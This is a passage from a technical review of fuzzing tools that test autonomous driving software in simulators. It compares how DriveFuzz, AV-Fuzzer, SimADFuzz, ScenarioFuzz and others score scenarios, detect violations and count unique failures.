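DriveFuzz keeps drive A, because −25 is lower than −13. If *c* is 1 instead, drive A scores −2.5 and drive B scores −8.5, so DriveFuzz keeps drive B. The two drives tie at *c* = 4. Kim and colleagues say they treated all the factors equally, but it isn't clear what equal treatment means when five terms count frames and the sixth is the inverse of a distance.

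In each cycle, DriveFuzz keeps the scenario with the lowest score, which indicates the worst driving. Yang and colleagues write that it selects the scenarios with the "highest fitness scores", which is correct if the minus sign is dropped from the formula so that a higher score means worse driving. Combining their description with the original formula would select the best-driven scenario instead. The scores in the conference slides are positive, apparently because they start from 100 instead of zero, but DriveFuzz still selects the lowest.

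A failure can also occur without a low driving quality score. Kim and colleagues give the example of an attacker who paints a fake curved lane on a straight road. If the ADS follows the fake lane smoothly onto the pavement, the score stays high until the violation.

### What DriveFuzz found in 2022

Kim and colleagues ran DriveFuzz from their 40 seeds on Autoware and on Behavior Agent, a simple driving system that comes with CARLA. They traced the violations to 34 bugs, 33 of them new.

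| | New bugs | Already known | Confirmed by developers at publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoware | 17 | 1 | 8 |
| Behavior Agent | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| CARLA itself | 3 | 0 | 2 |

Each bug in this table is a cause that can produce many violations. DriveFuzz records all messages between the simulator and the ADS. Kim and colleagues replayed these messages and checked each layer in turn, starting with whether the sensors had read the scene accurately and then whether perception had interpreted it correctly. Of the 30 bugs in the two driving systems, 17 were in planning, 8 in perception, 4 in actuation and 1 in sensing.

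One of the Behavior Agent bugs shows how the score guides the search. When the car slipped on a puddle, its wheels spun without moving it forward fast enough, so the controller kept applying more power. Once the tyres gripped dry road again, the car shot forward and lost control. DriveFuzz found this bug, which did not require another vehicle nearby, by placing puddles where they caused the most oversteer and hard acceleration, until one placement led to a violation.

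Other bugs were cruder. To save computation, Behavior Agent checked only its own lane for obstacles, so it hit vehicles in plain view when it turned at a junction. One CARLA map listed a dead end blocked by gas tanks as a usable lane. CARLA also sometimes failed to apply Autoware's steering commands properly, and in one case the car crashed into a building.

The seeds probably contributed a lot to these results. According to Kim and colleagues' analysis of what triggers each bug, 17 of the 30 depend on the place or the destination and don't require a particular NPC or a puddle. Autoware, for example, mistook the road at the bottom of a steep descent for an obstacle and stopped permanently. Two other bugs appeared as soon as the planner received a goal that was unreachable or faced the wrong way.

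The paper doesn't explain how such bugs got past the trial run of each seed. Kim and colleagues may have found some of them during that run, or some may have appeared only after a small disturbance.

### The comparison with AV-Fuzzer

Kim and colleagues compared DriveFuzz with AV-Fuzzer, which changes the speeds and manoeuvres of two vehicles and favours scenarios in which they come close to the ego vehicle. DriveFuzz reproduced all five kinds of crash that AV-Fuzzer had found. Kim and colleagues concluded that AV-Fuzzer could not find 26 of the 34 bugs that DriveFuzz found.

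That percentage comes from reading AV-Fuzzer's source code, not from running the two fuzzers against each other. AV-Fuzzer has no puddles, pedestrians or weather, and it reports only collisions between vehicles, so it can't find a bug that makes a car run a red light. This is good evidence that DriveFuzz can search a larger space, but it doesn't show which fuzzer finds vehicle collisions faster. A larger space can even slow down a search for one kind of failure. Yang and colleagues later ran both fuzzers from the same seeds.

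### Detection errors and running costs

Kim and colleagues tested whether DriveFuzz misses violations by causing them on purpose, for example by disabling the car's traffic-light detection or forcing it to steer left. They ran 100 scenarios for each of five kinds of violation, and DriveFuzz detected 496 of the 500 violations. The four it missed were lane invasions, and they attribute these misses to a known problem with CARLA's sensor.

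Violations in ordinary fuzzing are less obvious than those in the 2022 test. When Cao and colleagues checked 169 failed drives from DriveFuzz by hand in 2026, they disagreed with its labels in 13 cases (about 8%) and marked 19 as uncertain. The 2022 test is therefore a better guide to whether DriveFuzz notices obvious failures than to whether it labels every failure correctly.

In 2022, the simulator took up 94% of the running time, leaving about 9 of the average 150 seconds for DriveFuzz's own work. A better mutation method could therefore save time only by requiring fewer drives.

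Kim and colleagues ran four simulators in parallel and report finding all 34 bugs within a week. If all four ran without a break, that is about 16,000 drives, or roughly one bug per 470 drives.

### Does the score help?

Kim and colleagues tested the score's effect by running DriveFuzz on Autoware in three six-hour runs with the score switched on and three with it switched off. It found an average of 19 violations with the score and 10 without it.

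The difference is large, but the test was narrow. Both versions started from the same single seed, which had already revealed one of the bugs. All 19 violations came from three bugs, so the conference slides are wrong that feedback found about twice as many "bugs". It found about twice as many violations. Two of the three bugs were also unusually easy to find, because Autoware didn't try to avoid vehicles coming from behind or from the side. To trigger them, the search only had to bring a reckless NPC close to the car, which the distance term rewards directly. The test doesn't show how much the score helps with other seeds or with faults like the one involving puddles.

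*Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (Naziri and Stocco, 2025) later cites 19 violations in 360 minutes, or one failure every 19 minutes, as DriveFuzz's average. That rate comes from one seed with a known weakness, so it is a poor estimate for seeds in general.

DriveFuzz may also make too little use of near misses. In 2022, Kim and colleagues moved an obstacle back and forth to see when Autoware would clip it while turning. The crash happened only when the obstacle was between 14.6 and 15.26 metres from the car's starting position, a window of 66 centimetres. A fuzzer that picked the distance at random between 5 and 40 metres would hit that window about once in 53 tries.

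As Kim and colleagues describe the algorithm, each cycle mutates only the newest object or the weather. DriveFuzz can keep a scenario because the car almost hit a van, but in the next cycle it leaves the van where it is and adds something else, even though the near miss would be a good reason to move the van slightly.

Naziri and Stocco built a tool called Foresee, which searches failure-free drives for moments when a small change could have caused a collision. It then reruns only the stretch of driving around each moment, with a different model of vehicle or a different steering angle for the nearest NPC. DriveFuzz found up to 94% more failures with Foresee added.

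## How do other fuzzers search differently?

DriveFuzz keeps the ego vehicle on one route, adds objects one at a time and doesn't readjust an older object after a near miss. Other fuzzers differ in what they change and in how they follow up a promising drive. Several also try to predict which scenarios are worth simulating, because predicting takes far less time than simulating.

### AV-Fuzzer: changing how other cars drive

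*AV-FUZZER* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2020) changes only what the NPC vehicles do. It treats a scenario as a schedule of manoeuvres for each NPC, which can change speed, follow its lane or move to another lane. The tester fixes the road, the starting positions and the ego vehicle's destination.

The feedback score is the lowest value during the drive of

δ = *d*_safe − *d*_stop

where *d*_safe is how far the ego vehicle can travel before it hits something, and *d*_stop is how far it travels before it stops under comfortable braking. At 15 m/s, with comfortable braking of 3 m/s², *d*_stop is 15² ÷ (2 × 3) = 37.5 metres. If an NPC cuts in and leaves only 20 metres of free road, δ is −17.5. At 5 m/s the car could stop in about 4 metres, so the same gap would be safe. DriveFuzz's distance term would treat the two cases alike.

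AV-Fuzzer uses a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of scenarios and creates new ones from the more promising. It swaps NPCs between two scenarios with probability 0.4 and replaces one manoeuvre at random with probability 0.3. Li and colleagues want a low δ but describe selection as favouring high fitness scores, so anyone rebuilding the tool has to reverse the scale so that a lower δ gives a higher score.

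When a scenario comes close to a crash, AV-Fuzzer pauses the main search, fills a new population with copies of that scenario and mutates them at twice the usual rate. When the score stops improving on the average of the last five generations, it restarts by drawing 1,000 random scenarios and continuing with those whose NPC paths differ most from everything it has tried. It can project these paths from the manoeuvres, so choosing the scenarios requires no simulation.

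Li and colleagues used AV-Fuzzer to test Apollo on one freeway scene and one urban scene. It found five types of crash in the first 20 hours, then 46 more violations but no new type in another 180 hours. Reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error from rewards, found only two of the five types in 200 hours. AV-Fuzzer clearly searched better, but it had probably already found most of the types of crash that those two scenes could produce.

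### TM-Fuzzer and SimADFuzz: keeping traffic near the car

TM-Fuzzer changes the traffic during the drive, because an NPC that drives away from the ego vehicle soon stops testing it. According to Yang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, TM-Fuzzer adds vehicles ahead of the ego vehicle, driven by CARLA's Behavior Agent, and removes vehicles behind it. It also groups similar scenarios by cluster analysis to improve the quality of its tests. Unlike DriveFuzz, TM-Fuzzer places vehicles during the drive, so the fairness of a test depends on how far ahead they appear.

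SimADFuzz replaces idle traffic between drives instead. Yang, Zhou and Chen (2024), in *SimADFuzz*, published this fuzzer before their 2026 comparison, which doesn't include it. When SimADFuzz mutates a scenario, it removes an NPC in either of two cases:

- The NPC travelled less than 10 metres during the whole drive.
- The NPC's distance from the ego vehicle didn't shrink over any ten-second window.

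SimADFuzz then changes the routes of the ego vehicle and the remaining NPCs, and adds a new NPC on a random route for each one it removed.

For the second rule, SimADFuzz adds up the changes in distance from each moment to the next. The intermediate distances cancel out, so the sum depends only on the distances at the two ends of the window. The table below shows three of the overlapping windows from an invented example in which the ego vehicle meets three NPCs.

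| | Parked car | Approaching car | Passing car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance at 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20 s (m) | 80, 40, 5, 45, 85 | 60, 50, 40, 45, 55 | 12, 3, 40, 75, 110 |
| Change from 0 to 10 s | −75 | −20 | +28 |
| Change from 5 to 15 s | +5 | −5 | +72 |
| Change from 10 to 20 s | +80 | +15 | +70 |
| Result | Removed, because it never moved | Kept | Removed, because no window shows it getting closer |

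SimADFuzz removes the passing car, even though it came within 3 metres of the ego vehicle, closer than either of the others. The rule removes idle traffic, but it can also remove a vehicle involved in a near miss that lasts less than ten seconds. Some copies of the scenario may keep the car, because the mutation probability is only 0.5. The 10-metre rule has a similar weakness. One of the four collisions SimADFuzz found was with a stationary van, and the rule keeps such a van only if it moved at least 10 metres at some point in the drive.

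SimADFuzz also scores drives differently. Yang and colleagues object that DriveFuzz reduces a whole drive to a few counts and one minimum distance. If the car brakes for one vehicle 5 metres away and later for another at 7 metres, the minimum reflects only the first. SimADFuzz therefore uses a transformer network to estimate the probability of a violation from every vehicle's position, speed, acceleration and heading throughout the drive. It supplements this estimate with the closest approach, the number of unique violations, and a second model's prediction from the shape of the road.

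An algorithm called NSGA-II selects scenarios using all four measures without adding them together. It favours scenarios that no other scenario beats on one measure without doing worse on another. For example, it can keep both a drive with a closest approach of 2 metres and a predicted risk of 30% and one with 5 metres and 70%, because the first has the closer approach and the second has the higher predicted risk. The network needs data from a finished drive, so it helps SimADFuzz choose which scenarios to develop but can't filter out bad ones before they run.

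In a three-hour test, the full version found 24 unique violations, while a version that selected and mutated at random found 14. Distance-guided mutation also brought 35 NPCs within 50 metres of the ego vehicle, compared with 23 for random mutation.

### Predicting failures before the drive

AutoFuzz filters scenarios before it simulates them. It works within one of its hand-written situations and changes the weather, the road conditions and the other road users, but not the ego vehicle's route. A grammar built from CARLA's programming commands lists the fields of a scenario, their permitted values and any rules that link them. One rule, for example, limits a vehicle's speed to half that of another. Each generation then works as follows:

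1. A genetic algorithm proposes new scenarios. When the target is a collision, its score combines the ego vehicle's speed at impact, its closest approach to another object, and how near that object was to the centre of the camera's view.
2. A small neural network, trained on all earlier drives, estimates how likely each proposal is to cause a violation. AutoFuzz keeps the most likely ones.
3. If the network isn't confident about one of these, AutoFuzz calculates which small changes to the parameters would raise the estimate, and makes them.
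4. If the changes break a rule of the grammar, AutoFuzz adjusts them to fit.
5. AutoFuzz simulates the scenarios and uses the results to train the next network.

AutoFuzz also drops proposals that are too similar to violations it has already found. Unlike the later SimADFuzz, it adds its scores together, because Zhong and colleagues want as many different violations as possible rather than the best trade-offs between goals.

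ScenarioFuzz can change more of the scene, including the ego vehicle's route within the stored region of the map. It starts each seed with random values for everything. In later cycles, it takes the drive that scored worst on DriveFuzz's driving-quality formula and draws each new value from within five small steps of the old one. It can therefore slightly move a van that the car almost hit, which DriveFuzz doesn't do.

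In each cycle, ScenarioFuzz produces 100 candidates and uses a graph neural network to choose at most three to simulate. It turns each candidate into a graph of waypoints linked by paths, and marks where vehicles, pedestrians and traffic lights are. The network estimates the chance of failure from the graph and the weather, and ScenarioFuzz simulates up to three candidates with the highest estimates above 50%. With three cycles per seed, it simulates at most nine of up to 300 candidates.

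Even a weak filter can be worthwhile, because rejecting a candidate takes little computation. Wang and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.30 between the network's output and the actual results, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. They also report that the filter tends to miss speeding, standstills and errors outside the expected region.

SAMOTA estimates a scenario's scores rather than classifying it as a failure or non-failure. It combines many-objective search, which pursues several safety goals separately, with surrogate models, which approximate the simulator with less computation. SAMOTA can explore many scenarios with the surrogates and run only the promising ones in the simulator.

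In Wang and colleagues' adaptation of SAMOTA, the surrogate's output had a correlation of only 0.06 with the actual results. This is weak evidence against the original tool, because the adapted version chose from three preset ego routes and eight kinds of weather, and its surrogate received only these settings as input. The surrogate also predicted a continuous score, while ScenarioFuzz's network was trained to make the yes-or-no prediction on which Wang and colleagues compared the two.

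### Searching again around a near miss

Foresee, which Naziri and Stocco added to DriveFuzz, reruns selected moments of a safe drive with changes. It first finds NPCs that came near the ego vehicle and checks whether their paths crossed the ego vehicle's. If an NPC's path didn't cross, Foresee recalculates the ego vehicle's path with small errors in speed and turning rate, and checks whether the ego vehicle and the NPC could have come within 2 metres of each other. It ranks the resulting moments by risk, cuts a 6- or 10-second clip around each, and runs four altered versions of each clip.

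A clip isn't an exact replay. Foresee stores each NPC's position, direction and model, but Naziri and Stocco don't list speed among the stored data. Even so, Foresee found an average of 94 collisions for InterFuser, using 10-second clips and up to four moments per drive. Choosing moments at random produced 33, and a method that looks for unusual camera images produced 65. The differences were much smaller for TransFuser, another end-to-end ADS (28, 21 and 23, in the same order).

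Naziri and Stocco also tried cutting a clip around every second of every InterFuser drive. This exhaustive search found 233 collisions, and Foresee found about 40% as many. But the exhaustive search took around 43 days, with both clip lengths and three repetitions.

### Using a cheaper simulator

*SimFusion* (Sorokin, Dinler and colleagues, 2026) saves time by running some scenarios in a simpler simulator. In its tests with Autoware Mini, a Python version of Autoware, the simpler simulator uses simplified physics and gives the ADS the exact positions of obstacles, whereas in CARLA the ADS has to detect them from lidar data.

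Before the search, SimFusion runs a sample of scenarios in both simulators and trains a classifier to predict when they will agree on whether the ADS fails. During the search, it runs a scenario in the simulator that needs less compute if the predicted probability of agreement is above 0.8, and in the detailed one otherwise. Unlike with a surrogate model, the ADS still drives every scenario.

The two simulators gave the same result for 78.5% of scenarios with Autoware Mini and 62.3% with FrenetiX, a motion planner that Sorokin and colleagues tested in the BeamNG.tech simulator. Most of these matching results were safe drives, and only 1.7% of all scenarios failed in both simulators. SimFusion misses some failures. When Sorokin and colleagues reran a sample of scenarios that had passed in the less compute-intensive simulator, 20% failed in CARLA in the emergency-braking test and 16% failed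 in BeamNG.tech.

SimFusion still found 2.1 times as many failures on average as the detailed simulator alone. Sorokin and colleagues credit the classifier, but their figures suggest it contributed less than half of the gain. For FrenetiX, SimFusion found 44 failures per run and the detailed simulator alone found 16. SimFusion beat a version that chose between simulators at random by 22%, which implies that the random version found about 36. Roughly 70% of the gain therefore came without the classifier. Running more tests doesn't fully explain the rest, because in a scenario where another car cut in, SimFusion found 177 failures in slightly fewer tests than CARLA alone used to find 129.

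The classifier also takes time to set up. Collecting the training data for Autoware took 7.4 hours, more than twice as long as one campaign. Including that time, spread over six campaigns, raised the average time per failure from 44 to 62 seconds.

### Adding a language model

*Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Gu, Koufos and colleagues, 2026) divides a fuzzer's work among three programs that share their results. The first uses a language model to write scenarios with fog, rain or darkness. The second compares a drive under those conditions with the same drive without them. The third chooses which scenarios to develop further.

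Gu and colleagues call this work in progress, and their experiment is far simpler than a CARLA campaign. It uses the lightweight simulator HighwayEnv and a fixed set of driving rules, and represents bad visibility by adding errors to the positions and speeds given to the rules. On a highway, the full system found 52 failures per 100 scenarios, compared with 14 when the programs didn't share results. At a roundabout it found slightly fewer, 52 against 58, but each version ran for only 50 iterations, so this difference may well be chance. All versions used the language model, so the experiment tests the sharing of results, not whether a language model writes better scenarios than random mutation.

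### How far can a fuzzer move from its seed?

The more of a scenario a fuzzer can change, the less its results should depend on the starting scenario. The table's last column gives map waypoint coverage from Yang and colleagues' 2024 experiment, meaning the share of evenly spaced points on Town03's roads that the ego vehicle visited.

| Fuzzer | What it can change | Coverage of Town03 |
|---|---|---|
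| AV-Fuzzer | NPC manoeuvres only | 3.04% |
| AutoFuzz | Other road users and conditions, within a hand-written situation | |
| DriveFuzz | NPCs, puddles and weather, but not the ego route until the next seed | 13.85% |
| TM-Fuzzer | The traffic around the car, throughout the drive | 24.88% |
| ScenarioFuzz | Ego route within a region, NPCs, puddles and weather | |
| SimADFuzz | Ego route on the same road segment, NPCs, pedestrians and weather | 61.25% |

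Coverage only roughly indicates how far a fuzzer moves from one seed, because a fuzzer that uses more seeds also visits more roads.

AV-Fuzzer probably depends most on its seeds. If no permitted manoeuvre brings an NPC into the ego vehicle's path, further searching can't cause a collision between them. DriveFuzz and AutoFuzz can create such an encounter more easily, but they can't turn a straight road into a junction. TM-Fuzzer probably depends little on the traffic in its seed, because it soon replaces that traffic, but the seed's roads probably still matter.

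Wang and colleagues' results fit this prediction. They ran three fuzzers on Autoware for six hours on each of three kinds of road, using the same location for all three fuzzers, and counted the failing scenarios.

| Road | AV-Fuzzer | SAMOTA | ScenarioFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight road | 60 | 9 | 33 |
| Crossroads | 0 | 12 | 25 |
| T-junction | 4 | 5 | 40 |

AV-Fuzzer came first on the straight road and last at the crossroads. Its lead came partly from its preset route, since 28 of the 60 failures were red-light violations and Autoware couldn't recognise traffic lights in CARLA. Wang and colleagues adapted the two rival fuzzers themselves, so the totals may understate what the originals can do, but that doesn't explain why AV-Fuzzer's result changed so much between roads.

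Zhong and colleagues ran a narrower test of the effect of starting scenarios. They gave AutoFuzz and two competing methods 500 randomly chosen starting drives, then 100 or 1,000 collected by a genetic algorithm. AutoFuzz outperformed both each time, but all of these drives came from its own hand-written situations, so the test gives little evidence about other roads.

A fuzzer that can change almost everything in a scenario may still depend on its seeds when time is short. In Wang and colleagues' main experiment, ScenarioFuzz averaged only 72 drives per campaign on Autoware, which gave it few chances to turn an uneventful seed into a dangerous scenario.

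### What the developers reported

The next table gives the main result each tool's developers reported. The studies used different driving systems, starting scenarios and budgets, and they didn't all count the same thing, so a larger number in one row doesn't mean a better fuzzer.

| Tool | Driving system and simulator | Starting scenarios | Budget | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AV-Fuzzer (2020) | Apollo 3.5 in LGSVL | Two hand-made scenes | 10 hours per scene | 13 violations, against 5 for reinforcement learning and 1 for random search |
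| AutoFuzz (2021) | A camera-based neural network in CARLA | Four hand-written situations, with 500 starting drives each | 700 further drives, six runs | 10–39% more unique violations than the best rival |
| ScenarioFuzz (2024) | Six systems in CARLA | Map regions for ScenarioFuzz, random routes for DriveFuzz | 6 hours (12 for the slowest system), five runs | 103% more failing scenarios than DriveFuzz |
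| SimADFuzz (2024) | InterFuser in CARLA | The same random routes for all fuzzers | 6 hours | 35 unique violations, against 26 for TM-Fuzzer, 18 for DriveFuzz and 3 for AV-Fuzzer |
| Foresee (2025) | InterFuser and TransFuser in CARLA | 103 and 111 routes driven without failure | Up to 4 clips per route and 4 versions per clip, three runs | 129% more collisions than random clips |
| SimFusion (2026) | Autoware Mini in CARLA, FrenetiX in BeamNG.tech | Three situations with adjustable settings | 2.5 to 6 hours, six runs | 2.1 times as many failures as the detailed simulator alone |

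AV-Fuzzer's results vary with the set-up. It won in its developers' own test but came last in the SimADFuzz experiment. It also did badly against AutoFuzz on Apollo 6.0, finding 16 unique violations to AutoFuzz's 76. Zhong and colleagues blame its low mutation rate and a local search that starts from mutated copies of a single scenario. The later studies also used different driving systems and scenes, so it is hard to tell how much of AV-Fuzzer's worse results comes from the search itself.

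Yang and colleagues also misstate one of their 2024 results. They write that SimADFuzz found 27 more unique violations than DriveFuzz, but their totals of 35 and 18 give a difference of 17. The "32 more" in their abstract is the lead over AV-Fuzzer, the weakest of the three fuzzers it was compared with. Before testing, SimADFuzz's prediction models were trained on 1,000 drives of up to two minutes each. The six-hour budget doesn't appear to include this simulated driving, which could total up to 33 hours.

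In the ScenarioFuzz study, Wang and colleagues also ran DriveFuzz with ScenarioFuzz's seeds, which separates the benefit of the seeds from that of the search. Each total below is the sum of the average results for the six systems.

| | Drives | Failing scenarios | Share of drives that failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DriveFuzz with its own seeds | 389 | 199 | 51% |
| DriveFuzz with ScenarioFuzz's seeds | 998 | 314 | 31% |
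| ScenarioFuzz | 993 | 410 | 41% |

ScenarioFuzz found 211 more failing scenarios than DriveFuzz, and 115 of these came from changing the seeds alone. The new seeds cover smaller areas, so the drives were shorter and DriveFuzz could run over twice as many, although a smaller share of them failed. ScenarioFuzz's search then raised that share from 31% to 41%. The search's contribution varied greatly between driving systems. On TransFuser, DriveFuzz with the new seeds found 84 failing scenarios and ScenarioFuzz found 85. On Behavior Agent, they found 65 and 120.

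## What counts as a failure, and when are two failures the same?

A fuzzer's violation total depends on how its developers count. Zhong and colleagues, for example, counted only unique violations, those left after removing near-duplicates. The total also depends on the oracle, since a stricter speeding rule produces more violations even if the car drives the same way.

### Different rules for the same offence

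Yang and colleagues compared the oracles of seven fuzzers, all of which detect collisions. CARLA's built-in sensors detect collisions and lane invasions, but AutoFuzz uses a different lane rule, which flags cars that enter the oncoming lane, drive onto the shoulder or leave the road. A car that crosses a solid line between two lanes in the same direction triggers CARLA's lane sensor but doesn't break AutoFuzz's rule.

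The table compares three fuzzers' rules for other failures.

| Check | DriveFuzz | TM-Fuzzer | ScenarioFuzz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running a red light | Speed never drops below 0.1 km/h in the light's zone | Same | Same |
| Speeding | Above the limit, and still above it 3 seconds later | Above the limit, and more than 2 km/h above it 3 seconds later | Same as DriveFuzz |
| Standing still | 20 or 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |
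| Reaching the goal | Within 2 metres | Within 2 metres and below 0.1 km/h | Within 2 metres |

AutoFuzz has a different red-light rule, inherited from the CARLA Leaderboard. A car breaks it if its rear crosses the stop line after the light has turned red. Yang and colleagues describe this rule, but their overview of the seven fuzzers lists no red-light check for AutoFuzz. This may be because the rule is in the code but the search doesn't use it. Zhong and colleagues search only for collisions and cars that leave their side of the road.

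The table lists two standstill limits for DriveFuzz because the sources give different figures. Kim and colleagues give 60 seconds for their 2022 experiments and exclude legitimate stops, such as waiting at traffic lights. Yang and colleagues give 20 seconds as DriveFuzz's default. Both figures can be correct if the 2022 experiments didn't use the default. Anyone who reruns DriveFuzz should set the limit explicitly and report it.

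### Six shared detectors

Yang and colleagues gave every fuzzer in their comparison the same six detectors. In the table, *p* is the ego vehicle's speed and *t*₀ is the time of the check.

| Detector | Reports a violation if | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | CARLA's sensor registers contact with an object | |
| Lane invasion | CARLA's sensor registers that the car crossed a marking it may not cross | |
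| Speeding | *p*(*t*₀) > *l* and *p*(*t*₀ + *T*) > *l* + *δ*, where *l* is the speed limit | *T* = 3 s, *δ* = 0 km/h |
| Running a red light | *p* ≥ *r* at every measurement in the light's zone, or the car's rear has crossed the stop line | *r* = 0.1 km/h |
| Failure to reach the destination | The planner has no route left and the distance to the destination is more than *D* | *D* = 10 m |
| Stuck | *p*(*t*) < *p*_stuck at every moment from *t*₀ − *T* to *t*₀ | *p*_stuck = 1 km/h, *T* = 60 s |

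These settings are strict for some offences and lenient for others. The speeding detector allows no margin, the red-light detector reports a violation if the car breaks either of the two existing rules, and the formula for standing still makes no exception for a long red light. But a car that stops 5 metres from its goal passes, although it would fail under the fuzzers' own 2-metre limit.

The speeding formula compares only two moments, so a car that slows to the limit and speeds up again within 3 seconds still counts as speeding throughout. This didn't affect the results, because none of the five fuzzers triggered a speeding violation.

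Yang and colleagues added the detectors without changing the fuzzers' original code. If a fuzzer still uses its own oracle to decide when a drive ends or which scenario to develop, the shared detectors standardize how failures are counted but not how the fuzzer searches for them.

### One drive, several verdicts

Suppose the ego vehicle makes the following drive on a road with a limit of 30 km/h:

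1. It drives at 31 km/h for 5 seconds.
2. It stands still for 25 seconds on an empty road.
3. It stops for 2 seconds in the zone of a red light, then drives through while the light is still red.

The table applies each rule separately.

| Event | DriveFuzz | TM-Fuzzer | ScenarioFuzz | Shared detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 31 km/h for 5 seconds | Violation | Pass | Violation | Violation |
| 25 seconds at a standstill | Violation at 20 s, pass at 60 s | Pass | Pass | Pass |
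| Stop, then drive through red | Pass | Pass | Pass | Violation |

This drive has no failures under TM-Fuzzer's rules. All three fuzzers' own rules miss the most dangerous event, driving through the red light, because the car's speed dropped below 0.1 km/h in the zone. Only the stop-line rule in the shared detectors flags it.

The 2022 design of DriveFuzz also ends a drive at the first violation. It would stop this drive for speeding by 1 km/h before the ego vehicle reached the red light, so a strict rule for a minor offence can prevent the fuzzer from finding a serious one.

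Apollo has made a similar mistake at a red light. *Doppelgänger Test Generation for Revealing Bugs in Autonomous Driving Software* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes how Apollo 7.0 braked for a changing light and stopped on top of the stop line. Because its front had passed the line, the planner no longer took the light into account, and the car drove off on red and finished its left turn. A police officer told the researchers that a driver would get a ticket for this. The stop-line rule flags this case, but the zone rule doesn't if the car stopped inside the zone.

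The zone rule may also be too strict. A driver who rolls towards a red light and crosses after it turns green never drops below 0.1 km/h. The published formula doesn't specify whether measurements stop when the light changes, so this lawful drive might count as a violation.

### When do two events count as one?

A single mistake can trigger a detector several times, for example when a car wobbles across a lane marking. Yang and colleagues treat a report as a duplicate if there is another report that meets three conditions:

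- It has the same type.
- It is less than 30 metres away.
- It is less than 10 seconds apart.

The following five events are invented.

| Event | Type | Time | Position along the road |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Lane invasion | 100 s | 0 m |
| B | Lane invasion | 106 s | 20 m |
| C | Lane invasion | 112 s | 40 m |
| D | Collision | 112 s | 40 m |
| E | Lane invasion | 700 s | 0 m |

A and B match because they are 20 metres and 6 seconds apart, and so are B and C, which also match. A and C don't match because they are 40 metres and 12 seconds apart. D doesn't match any of the others because it is a different type, and E doesn't match A because it happened ten minutes later.

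The rule is symmetric, so if A is a duplicate of B, then B is also a duplicate of A. Taken literally, it removes A, B and C, and no lane invasion from that incident remains. A program has to decide which event to keep, and reasonable choices give different totals:

| Method | Events kept | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Remove every event that has a match | D, E | 2 |
| Remove an event if it matches any earlier event | A, D, E | 3 |
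| Remove an event only if it matches an earlier event that was kept | A, C, D, E | 4 |

Yang and colleagues' paper doesn't specify the method. The choice probably matters little when events are far apart, but it could matter for a car that repeatedly drifts over a line.

How "time" is measured may matter more. If the timestamps run through the whole campaign, the rule mostly removes repeats within one drive. Cutting the same corner in 20 successive drives then counts as 20 unique violations. If the clock restarts with each drive, many of these violations would merge, because the car would reach the corner at about the same time in each drive.

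The results suggest that many violations counted as unique happen in the same place. On InterFuser, TM-Fuzzer's two campaigns in Town05 produced 103 lane invasions at crossroads. The map has 13 crossroads, so each campaign averaged about four invasions per crossroads. Some of these may have happened on different turns, but a violation can clearly be counted as unique without being in a new place, let alone revealing a new fault.

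### Comparing scenarios instead of events

AutoFuzz decides whether violations are unique by comparing the scenarios that caused them. Two violations of the same type are unique if at least *th*₁% of the fields the fuzzer can change differ. A field with separate options, such as a car's colour, differs if the two values aren't identical. A numerical field differs if the two values are at least *th*₂% of the permitted range apart. In Zhong and colleagues' example, where speed can range from 0 to 10 metres per second and *th*₂ is 15%, speeds of 3 and 4 count as the same because the gap is only 10% of the range.

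One of AutoFuzz's situations has 26 changeable fields. If *th*₁ is 10%, two crashes must differ in at least three of them to count as unique. Suppose the ego vehicle hits the same stopped car twice, but the second scenario has a different paint colour, more cloud and a faster pedestrian on a distant pavement. AutoFuzz counts two unique violations, even if none of these changes affected the crash. Zhong and colleagues introduced the threshold to limit this problem, which was worse under an earlier definition that required only one field to differ. But the threshold can also merge crashes that should be counted separately. For example, changing one car's speed may make it block the view of a pedestrian and cause a different kind of crash, but AutoFuzz would not count that crash as unique because only one field differs.

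AutoFuzz compares scenarios, so it can reject a near-duplicate before simulating it. Yang and colleagues' method needs the position and time of an event, so it can identify duplicates only after the drive.

Neither method identifies the fault in the software. One bug that Kim and colleagues found, for example, caused a collision in some scenarios and a lane invasion in others. Yang and colleagues' rule would count these as two violations because their types differ. The number of bugs is closer to what a developer wants to know, but counting bugs takes far more work.

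### Whose fault was it?

The ADS isn't always to blame for a violation. In one collision that Yang and colleagues examined, another car ran a red light while LMDrive was crossing a junction legally. In another case, an NPC had stopped illegally on the ego vehicle's route, and the detector reported the ego vehicle as stuck even though it was queuing properly.

Yang and colleagues checked 100 randomly chosen violations that TM-Fuzzer had found on InterFuser and judged 13 to be false positives, meaning that the ego vehicle hadn't caused them. They then designed filters to remove such cases and tested the filters in a new 10-hour campaign in Town01, again with TM-Fuzzer and InterFuser.

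| | Sample of 100: false / reported | New campaign: false / reported | New campaign with filters: false / reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 12 / 34 | 9 / 17 | 2 / 10 |
| Lane invasion | 0 / 44 | 12 / 14 | 0 / 2 |
| Stuck | 1 / 17 | 1 / 5 | 0 / 4 |
| Running a red light | 0 / 4 | | |
| Failure to reach the destination | 0 / 1 | | |
| Total | 13 / 100 | 22 / 36 | 2 / 16 |

The false-positive rates of 13% and 61% aren't comparable, because the standard for lane invasions changed. In the sample of 100, a reported invasion counted as true if the ego vehicle crossed the line at all. In the new campaign, Yang and colleagues counted brief crossings as false. By the earlier standard, the new campaign would probably have had 10 false reports out of 36, or 28%. The collision rates, 35% and 53%, are easier to compare, but with only 34 and 17 cases, the difference could easily be due to chance.

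The filters work as follows:

- **Collision:** The ego vehicle is responsible if the impact is on its front, and not responsible if it is on its rear. If the impact is on a side, the ego vehicle is responsible unless it was stationary.
- **Lane invasion:** A crossing doesn't count if the car returns to its lane within 5 seconds.
- **Stuck:** A standstill doesn't count if another road user within 10 metres, in the half-circle ahead of the ego vehicle, is also moving at less than 1 km/h.

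In this test, the filters removed 20 of the 22 false reports and none of the 14 true ones. That would save a tester a lot of checking, but the test covers a single campaign with one fuzzer and one ADS. The perfect result for lane invasions is also partly circular, because the filter removes brief crossings and the reviewers labelled brief crossings as false.

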